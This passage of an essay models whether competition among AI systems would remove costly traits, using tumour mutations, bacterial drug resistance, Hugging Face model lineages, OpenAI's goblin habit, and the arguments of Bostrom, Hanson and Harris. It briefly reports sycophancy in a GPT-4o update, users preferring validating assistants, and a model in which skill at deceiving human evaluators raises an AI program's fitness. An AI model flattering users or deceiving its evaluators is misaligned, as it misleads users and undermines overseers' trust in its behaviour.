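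For passengers, this ratio was 0.56 in tumours with at most three mutations in their protein-coding DNA, which suggests that selection had removed about 44% of the protein-changing passengers. In tumours with more than ten mutations, the ratio was 0.93, so selection had removed very few. The low-mutation group contained only 83 tumours, about 1% of the total, but random samples of the same size from the other tumours rarely gave such a low ratio. In tumours with more mutations, the genes for refolding and breaking down damaged proteins were also more active, a sign that the passengers were still causing harm.

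Tilk and colleagues estimated the size of that harm by simulating tumours that gained drivers and passengers at random. They kept the simulations that best matched the real mutation patterns and the ages at which people develop cancer. In the best fit, a new passenger lowered fitness by an average of 1.03%, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 4%. In the simulated tumours that became cancers, about five drivers raised fitness by a total of 119%, while several dozen passengers lowered it by a total of 46%.

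These totals are results of a fitted model, not measurements of how fast tumour cells grow. The model treats the cells as well mixed and leaves out much of cancer biology, and Tilk and colleagues call its estimates "highly provisional". The model does show that costs of about 1% could accumulate in populations that grow to a million cells, where any one of these costs would rarely spread through the whole population by luck alone.

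Only about 5% of the passengers in the model spread by riding along with a new driver. Most accumulated through *Muller's ratchet*. When harmful mutations arise faster than selection can remove them, every line of cells has some, and chance sometimes eliminates the line with the fewest. Something similar could happen to refund agents if each redesign added a few small overheads and nobody kept an old version without them. Every agent available to shops would then have unnecessary overheads, and choosing the best one would still leave most of them in place.

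### Separating an improvement from its passengers

Developers can separate harmful changes to software from beneficial ones, much as sex separates mutations in yeast. *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a review, describes yeast populations that did not mix their genes, in which harmful mutations took over alongside strongly beneficial ones. In populations that did mix their genes, the harmful mutations became separated from the beneficial ones, and selection removed them.

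Separating the new order lookup from the checks makes a large difference even if it happens only occasionally. If 1% of the copies made each round from agents with both get only the lookup, about a third of agents still run the checks after about 80 rounds, when the lookup has spread through nearly the whole market. Almost all of them would still run the checks if nobody separated the two.

How easily developers can copy one trait without the others depends on where the traits are. A vendor can copy one tool or one paragraph of a prompt and leave the rest. Habits in a model's weights are harder to separate because each weight affects many behaviours, and a customer who rents a closed model can't isolate one ability. Traits with small costs are therefore more likely to spread alongside useful ones in whole models than in the tools and prompts around them.

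### Removing a trait in one release

An edit can take only days. The Chinese company Xiaomi launched its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026. According to Wu and colleagues, the company's own analysis found that the model sometimes repeated the same tool call with identical inputs in a single response, which wastes computing. Three days after the launch, Xiaomi replaced the model, under the same name, with a version that repeated itself less. Such a small overhead would have taken many years to disappear if its removal had depended on the earlier version losing customers to rivals.

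If a developer has a fixed chance per release of noticing an overhead and deleting it, the average number of releases before this edit is one divided by that chance. Selection takes 914 rounds to remove a 1% overhead, so editing is faster if the chance is above about one in 900. With a 5% chance and a release every seven weeks, the average wait is less than three years, compared with about 120 years for selection.

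Whether developers notice a trait depends on what they measure as well as how much it harms performance. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks where mistakes matter, but their scores on standard benchmarks did not fall. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have missed this large increase in errors. Similarly, OpenAI's standard evaluations and user-preference data did not reveal that an update to GPT-4o had made the model too ready to approve of whatever users said. The company later withdrew the update.

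Some traits that harm users also help a model spread. Wu and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which had 2,405 participants. Advice that validated participants' behaviour made them less willing to repair a conflict, yet they preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more. Competition for users would favour this trait, so a developer who wanted to remove it would have to work against selection.

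Developers can also keep a trait that competition would remove, as OpenAI accepts the overhead of its monitoring. If the refund agents' vendor wants truthful messages, it can put the checks back in every new version, no matter how many customers prefer the cheaper agent.

### Keeping a trait but lowering its cost

A trait's drawback can also be offset without removing the trait, as often happens in bacteria. Mutations that make bacteria resistant to a drug tend to slow their growth, but later mutations elsewhere in the genome can compensate for this while the bacteria stay resistant.

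*Bacteria can compensate the fitness costs of amplified resistance genes* reports an experiment in which 16 resistant mutants each evolved in three separate lines for 100 generations, with the antibiotic at 24 times the concentration that normally stops growth. Most of the mutants recovered some or all of the growth they had lost, and several grew about as fast as the original strains. They could not have survived that dose without resistance, so the experiment does not show whether they would have lost it once the drug was gone. But *The Role of Compensatory Mutations in the Emergence of Drug Resistance* cites studies of *E. coli* in which compensatory mutations arose both with and without the drug, and others in which *Salmonella* that passed through mice became fitter and stayed resistant.

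*Interaction with a phage gene underlie costs of a β-lactamase* describes one such improvement in bacteria that had a resistance gene on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. The plasmid slowed their growth at first, but after further evolution it no longer did. The researchers then replaced the evolved plasmid with the original one. It didn't slow the evolved bacteria's growth either, so the change must have been in the chromosome. The refund agents' developer could do something similar by storing the refund rules in a form that is quicker to search, so that the same checks use less computing.

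An offset of this kind differs from a general improvement. *The genomic basis of adaptation to the fitness cost of rifampicin resistance* points out that resistant bacteria can also recover through mutations that would help any strain. These mutations leave the cost of resistance in place, so a non-resistant strain with the same mutations would still grow faster. A better order lookup is a general improvement in this sense because it helps agents with and without the checks equally, whereas a faster way of searching the rules makes the checks themselves take less time.

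Offsetting a trait's disadvantage may be more likely than losing the trait, because there may be more ways to do it. Suppose that for every redesign that drops the checks, ten keep the checks but reduce their disadvantage by 90%. A redesign of the second kind has an advantage of 0.9% over the original, compared with 1% for the lean variant, so it is the first to found a lasting line about 90% of the time. Once this redesign has taken over, a new lean variant has an advantage of only 0.1% over it. The lean variant's chance of founding a lasting line falls from 2% to 0.2%, and it needs about ten times as many rounds to take over.

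The biological evidence on whether resistance persists without the drug is mixed. *Simulating the host niche*, a review, reports that mutations offsetting the cost of resistance allowed rifampicin-resistant bacteria, including those that cause tuberculosis, to persist after the drug was withdrawn. *Rapid Decline of Ceftazidime Resistance in Antibiotic-Free and Sublethal Environments* notes that such mutations often spread rather than ones that restore the original gene, and that some resistance has no cost to begin with. But it also reports that resistance can decline rapidly without the drug, depending on the drug and the bacteria's other genes.

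One reason for these differences is that the offset is often incomplete. *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance* argues that resistance therefore still reduces fitness, which favours bacteria that lose it. But the offsetting mutations also tend to reduce fitness in bacteria without resistance, the paper adds, so a cell that loses only the resistance may gain little. An agent's checks could become hard to remove in the same way. If later steps came to rely on the notes the checks produce, deleting the checks alone would cause errors, and a developer would have to redesign those steps to get the full saving.

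### Fast, directed changes on Hugging Face

The records of open models suggest that developers change some traits far faster than selection against a small cost could. Laufer and colleagues traced model lineages, most of them short, and compared the descriptions developers attach to related models. Fine-tunes of the same parent resembled one another more than they resembled the parent.

Random changes would make a model more similar to its parent than to its siblings. If each new model randomly changed a fifth of its parent's traits, it would share 80% of its traits with its parent but only about 64% with a sibling. Siblings can be more similar to each other than to their parent only if different developers tend to change the same traits in the same way.

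The individual changes also have clear directions. The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 links from parent to child, usually from a restrictive licence to a more permissive one, even where this may have broken the parent's terms. Lists of supported languages became shorter and shifted towards English. The child's *model card*, the document that describes a model and its uses, was on average about half as long as the parent's. About 30% of child models had cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". By comparison, selection against a 1% cost can change a trait's share of the population by at most about a quarter of a percentage point per round.

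The shrinking model cards do not necessarily reflect selection against the work of writing documentation. Selection requires models with shorter cards to leave more descendants because their cards are shorter, and Laufer and colleagues measured how cards change from parent to child, not how card length affects the number of descendants. A card can lose half its length in one step, without any competition, because a developer is in a hurry or a software tool fills in a template. The models with the most descendants are often base models from large companies, which probably have longer cards than most. If so, selection might even favour long cards while developers keep shortening them.

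The data are also limited to descriptions of models, not their weights or behaviour, and some trends may come from changes to the website's forms and tools. A better test of selection would compare sibling models that differ only in the length of their cards, and count how many models developers later build on each.

When edits are this frequent, whether they tend to add or remove the checks matters much more than a small cost. Suppose that in each round 10% of agents with the checks lose them in a redesign, while 2% of agents without them gain them. The share of agents with the checks then settles at about 17% if the checks cost nothing, and at about 16% if they cost 1%. With the two rates reversed, it settles at about 83% or 82%. A forecast of whether the checks survive in such a market should therefore draw on what developers do when they redesign an agent.

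### How a verbal habit spread and was edited out

The goblin references in OpenAI's models involved both linkage and editing. OpenAI deliberately edited the models' style by rewarding a "Nerdy" personality, and the creature words came along with the playfulness it wanted.

OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many such mentions, and OpenAI found that the words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were overused too. Customers who moved to a newer model for its abilities also got its habit of mentioning these creatures.

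OpenAI noticed the habit well before removing it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention creatures a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time. The company traced the habit to the reward only after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4, when it used its coding agent Codex to compare training answers with and without the words.

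GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI needed a quicker fix for Codex. It added an instruction to the system prompt, which users soon found. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the instruction forbids talk of goblins and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. This suppressed the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users switch the instruction off. The fix adds a small overhead, since the model has to process about 25 extra words.

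GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 are four numbered releases apart. Over four rounds, a 1% cost would lower a trait's share from 50% to 49%, so selection against a small cost could not explain the habit's rise or its removal. Training rewarded the habit at first, and OpenAI did not report whether it ever lost the company customers or noticeably increased the computing bill. The case is therefore good evidence that a trait can pass from one model to the next and that developers can edit it out, but it does not measure how fast competition removes a cost. The creatures were also easy to see. Users would not have complained about a hidden step that used 1% more computing, and OpenAI might not have looked for it.

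## What if conditions stop changing?

The changes that interrupt selection may eventually stop. Engineers could find nearly all the useful designs that physics allows, and what AI systems compete on could stop changing. A trait's disadvantage could then stay constant for as long as competition lasts. Each round would lower the ratio of systems with the trait to systems without it by the same proportion, so even a tiny disadvantage would eventually reduce the share of systems with the trait to almost nothing.

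This argument also requires that lean variants already exist or keep arising, and that nothing restrains their competition with variants that carry the cost. In a finite population, the cost must be large enough for its effect to outweigh chance. For a cost of 0.01%, the population must contain well over 10,000 separate candidates for copying.

If these conditions hold, a cost of 0.01% reduces the share of carriers from 99% to 1% in 92,000 rounds. That takes about 12,000 years at one round every seven weeks, or 250 years at one round a day. Either period is very long for a company but short for a civilisation that lasts millions of years. With a cost of one part in a trillion, the same fall would take about 25 billion years at one round a day, which is longer than the universe has existed.

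### Bostrom's hobbyists

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) made an early version of this argument about human minds. He imagines *uploads*, which are human minds copied onto computers. Some uploads replace parts of their own thinking with more efficient specialised modules, such as one for arithmetic and another for language. Others prefer to do these things themselves, as some people prefer to grow their own vegetables. The more efficient uploads gradually outcompete these hobbyists. In a second scenario, uploads that work without a break displace those that keep time for friendship, humour and art. Bostrom argues that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either outcome, but he does not predict them.

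Bostrom argues that many human preferences survive because conditions have changed faster than people could adapt. For example, couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. He expects that humans would evolve preferences better suited to having many descendants if technology and society stopped changing. Uploads could adapt much sooner, because they could copy themselves almost instantly and their population might double within days.

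A type of agent can lose the competition without dying out. If lean refund agents doubled in number every round, carriers with a 0.01% disadvantage would nearly double too. Their number would keep growing even as their share of the market fell towards zero. Bostrom would still count this as a disaster for a type of mind that people value, because faster-growing rivals would use up resources it could have used.

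Bostrom's remedy is to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising the minds that people want to keep. If a trait slowed its carriers' growth by only 0.01%, a tiny subsidy that made them grow 0.01% faster would cancel the disadvantage. But Bostrom warns that if only one country did this, it would grow more slowly than countries that did not, and selection would act between countries instead. The country might even drop the policy before it fell behind, because it expected that to happen.

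Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton* could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a world government, a stable alliance or a shared moral code with some means of enforcement. He acknowledges that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

This conclusion seems too strong for very small disadvantages. With only about 200 countries, luck matters far more than a disadvantage of 0.01%. A country that accepted that disadvantage to protect a goal could easily outlast its rivals. Bostrom's reasoning applies much better to a policy that reduced a country's growth by several per cent each round.

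### How many rounds would space settlement take?

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled how selection would shape civilisations that spread through space. In his model, a ship lands at an unsettled star, and its colony gathers resources for a while before launching more ships. Nobody enforces property rights over unsettled stars, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. Hanson assumes that colonies act independently and that their values differ or can mutate. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, which he finds plausible once physicists know the laws of nature well and engineers have explored a very wide range of designs.

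After enough steps, the settlers at the frontier are those that travel at the highest average speed they can sustain. If settlers there could still increase their numbers from one generation to the next, some could give up part of this growth to launch earlier, with fewer ships. They would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until no growth is left to trade for speed, and on average only one ship from each colony survives to found another. Settlers with a goal that used even a small part of their colony's resources would then fall behind.

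Hanson's result depends on many steps. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, notes that settlements are close together in Hanson's model, which gives selection many generations to act. Settlement over long distances could take very few generations. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that a civilisation spanning many stars could launch ships towards the whole reachable universe with modest amounts of energy and resources. In the version Sandberg summarises, probes travel directly to every reachable galaxy, build more probes there and send those to all the galaxy's stars.

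The expansion of the universe also limits the number of steps. Because distant galaxies are receding, even a ship travelling at the speed of light could never reach those now more than about 15 billion light years away. Sandberg suggests that stops to gather resources might reasonably be about 330 million light years apart, which gives about 47 steps to the edge of the reachable region.

Suppose that a goal makes its carriers found 0.01% fewer settlements at each step, and that half of the first settlers have it.

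| Route | Steps | Carriers at the end | Smallest cost that could take carriers from 99% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to each galaxy, then to each star | 2 | 49.995% | 99% |
| To the edge of the reachable universe, with long flights between stops | 47 | 49.9% | 18% |
| Across the Milky Way, ten light years at a time | 10,000 | 27% | 0.09% |
| To the edge of the reachable universe, ten light years at a time | 1.5 billion | practically none | 0.0000006% |

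Only the last route removes the goal, and it isn't realistic because there are few stars to stop at between galaxies. Even if conditions didn't change at all during the expansion, a cost of 0.01% would remain because there would be too few rounds to remove it.

The result is very different if the goal slows the ships. Over a billion light years, a ship that travels 0.01% slower than a rival moving at nearly the speed of light arrives about 100,000 years later. If both head for the same unclaimed galaxies, the slower one loses them all in a single step. Sandberg calculates that over this distance, delaying the launch by a year is worthwhile if it increases the ship's speed by about one part in a billion. The outcome of such a race depends on how much the goal slows the ships, which may be extremely little.

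Settlers can postpone acting on a goal. Those who want to build happy societies could first expand as fast as anyone else, then build those societies once nothing remained to be claimed. Until then, their ships would only need to carry instructions for building those societies, which would add very little to the data a self-copying probe needs anyway. If the instructions slowed a ship by one part in a trillion, it would arrive about four days late after ten billion light years. Accidents and differences between routes would probably cause much larger delays, so luck would decide most of these races. The handicap would eventually be decisive in an endless universe, but the region settlers can reach is too small for that.

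Postponement doesn't help every goal. The refund agents can't postpone their checks until competition ends, because customers need accurate messages now. And a postponed goal is useful only if the settlers still hold it at the end of the journey and act on it. Hanson notes that he does not model how selection might change the settlers' preferences along the way.

Once settlers have claimed everything, territories may stop competing with one another, however long conditions stay the same. Sandberg assumes that nobody attacks a settled territory for its resources, because its owners could destroy the resources before an invader gained anything. Agents within each territory could still compete, so a costly goal might not survive there.

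### What exact copying does to selection

Exact copying could protect a goal for a very long time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) could preserve detailed descriptions of values perfectly and run institutions that pursued those values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. The paper's examples are making all major decisions democratically and enforcing a ban on certain weapons. A civilisation could also store whole minds and ask them how its values apply to unforeseen situations.

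Digital error correction makes such precise copying possible. A simple method is to keep several copies of a file, compare them regularly and correct any copy that differs from the majority. If each stored bit has a one in a million chance of flipping between comparisons, the chance that most copies have a given bit wrong is about three in a trillion with three copies and about one in 100,000 trillion with five.

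Error correction can stop selection altogether by cutting off the supply of lean variants. Suppose a million agents all have a trait that reduces their fitness by 0.01%, and flipping a single bit would remove it, producing a lean variant. There is one round an hour. Without error correction, one lean variant appears per round on average, and each has a 0.02% chance of founding a lasting line, so the average wait for a successful one is 5,000 rounds. Its line then takes about 276,000 rounds to reduce the carriers of the trait to a single agent, which brings the whole process to about 32 years. If each agent keeps five copies of its code, the average wait for a successful lean variant is about 57 billion years.

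When lean variants already exist, exact copying helps selection instead. The next table compares the two cases for a cost of 0.01%. In the middle column, one in every 10,000 copies differs from its parent in whether it has the trait.

| Carriers at the start | With copying errors | With exact copying |
|---|---|---|
| Half | Settles at 38% | Falls to 1% in about 46,000 rounds, then keeps falling |
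| All | Settles at 38% | Stays at 100% |

Copying errors therefore let selection get started when everyone is a carrier, but they also prevent it from finishing.

Bostrom makes a similar point about people. Even perfect copying would not save the hobbyists, he argues, if the original population included some people who would give up anything to have more copies of themselves, because those people would multiply and eventually dominate. Preventing random errors would not be enough either, since minds can also change by learning, gaining new abilities or exchanging modules. Preventing all such change might require a society that banned experiments and never reorganised itself. Bostrom suggests a milder safeguard: an upload could give a trusted copy of itself the power to reverse any change that turns out badly.

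Finnveden and colleagues rely on institutions as well as exact copying, and the institutions may matter more for a goal that makes a system less competitive. Even if the goal is stored perfectly, a system that has it is still at a disadvantage against a rival without it. To protect the goal indefinitely, the institutions would have to stop people from building such rivals or make up for the disadvantage.

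### AI systems that design their successors

Exact copying is also central to Harris's theory of AI programs that design their own successors. In this theory, a program's immediate success matters less than the success of its whole line of descendants, which Harris measures with the *lineage exponent*. This is the long-run limit of the geometric mean, over generations, of the line's average fitness.

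Suppose a refund agent with the checks has a fitness of 0.99, and all its later descendants have a fitness of 1.02. An agent without the checks has a fitness of 1, and its later descendants 1.01. The line with the checks starts behind, but it is ahead after three generations and eventually takes over. A small initial disadvantage therefore doesn't show that a lineage will lose, because the agent may be better at designing successors.

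Harris proves that when a population consists of two types and one has a higher long-run growth factor, the other dies out, however small the gap. This is a precise form of the argument from settled conditions, but the gap has to last. Suppose the checks reduce growth by 1% in the first round, and this reduction shrinks by a tenth every round because engineers keep finding more efficient ways to run them. All the reductions then add up to only about 10%. Systems with the checks that start with half the market never fall below 47% of it, even though the checks always slow their growth slightly.

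Harris shows that such a process need not even make the population fitter. His simplest example is a single line in which each program designs one successor. If every successor is worse than its parent, fitness falls in each generation, and selection can't prevent this because each generation has only one program.

Even when there are rivals, bad new designs can lower mean fitness faster than selection raises it. In one generation, selection raises mean fitness by the variance in fitness divided by the mean, a result that goes back to Fisher. If half the agents are carriers, with fitness 0.01% lower than the rest, and all are otherwise identical, the gain is about 2.5 parts per billion. If new designs are worse than their parents by more than that on average, mean fitness falls.

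Harris finds that two further assumptions are enough to rule out a lasting decline. One is that programs' fitness has an upper limit. The other, which he calls *η-locking*, is that every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. Under these assumptions, mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to it.

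The proof compares how fast different groups can grow. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 1 and the chance of locking is 1%, and take any level between 0.99 and 1, such as 0.9999. Eventually, some program exceeds this level and produces a locked copy, whose line then multiplies by more than 0.9999 in every generation. All other programs grow more slowly. Those with a fitness of 0.9999 or less can't grow faster than that, and fitter programs that are not locked lose at least 1% of their offspring to locked lines, so their unlocked lines grow by a factor of at most 0.99. The locked lines above 0.9999 therefore take over. The same reasoning works for levels even closer to 1.

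Permanent copying is essential here. Harris also considers a weaker condition, in which every program has some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, but that successor may design worse ones. Mean fitness can then fluctuate forever. If fitness has no upper limit, even permanent copying is not enough to get rid of unfit programs, because a new program's offspring may outnumber everything before it, and a large fraction of those offspring may be failures.

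The theorem is about low fitness, not any particular trait, so the checks can survive if agents with them can also reach the highest fitness. Harris does analyse one case in which a program's capability and its skill at deceiving human evaluators add to its fitness independently, and both rise to their highest reachable values. The same proof applies to the checks if dropping them adds a fixed amount to fitness, lean variants are reachable, and whether a successor has the checks is unrelated to the rest of its design. Agents with the checks then die out, however small the amount. But programs that design their successors as a whole may well not decide on the checks separately, and Harris does not estimate how many generations these changes would take.

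The theorem also assumes that conditions have settled. Fitness in the model depends on the program and not on the date. The model can still represent changing conditions because no program appears in more than one generation, so later versions of the same design can be treated as different programs with different fitness. Locking rules this out, since every locked copy must always be exactly as fit as the original. If a regulator introduced fines for misleading messages in generation 500, exact copies of a refund agent would have the same code as before but different fitness, and the proof would fail. Harris's theorem therefore describes what happens after conditions settle, and can't be used to argue that selection will finish before they change.

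Under the same assumptions, locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, and new designs become a very small share of it. A population that had adapted completely to stable conditions could therefore be slow to respond if those conditions changed.
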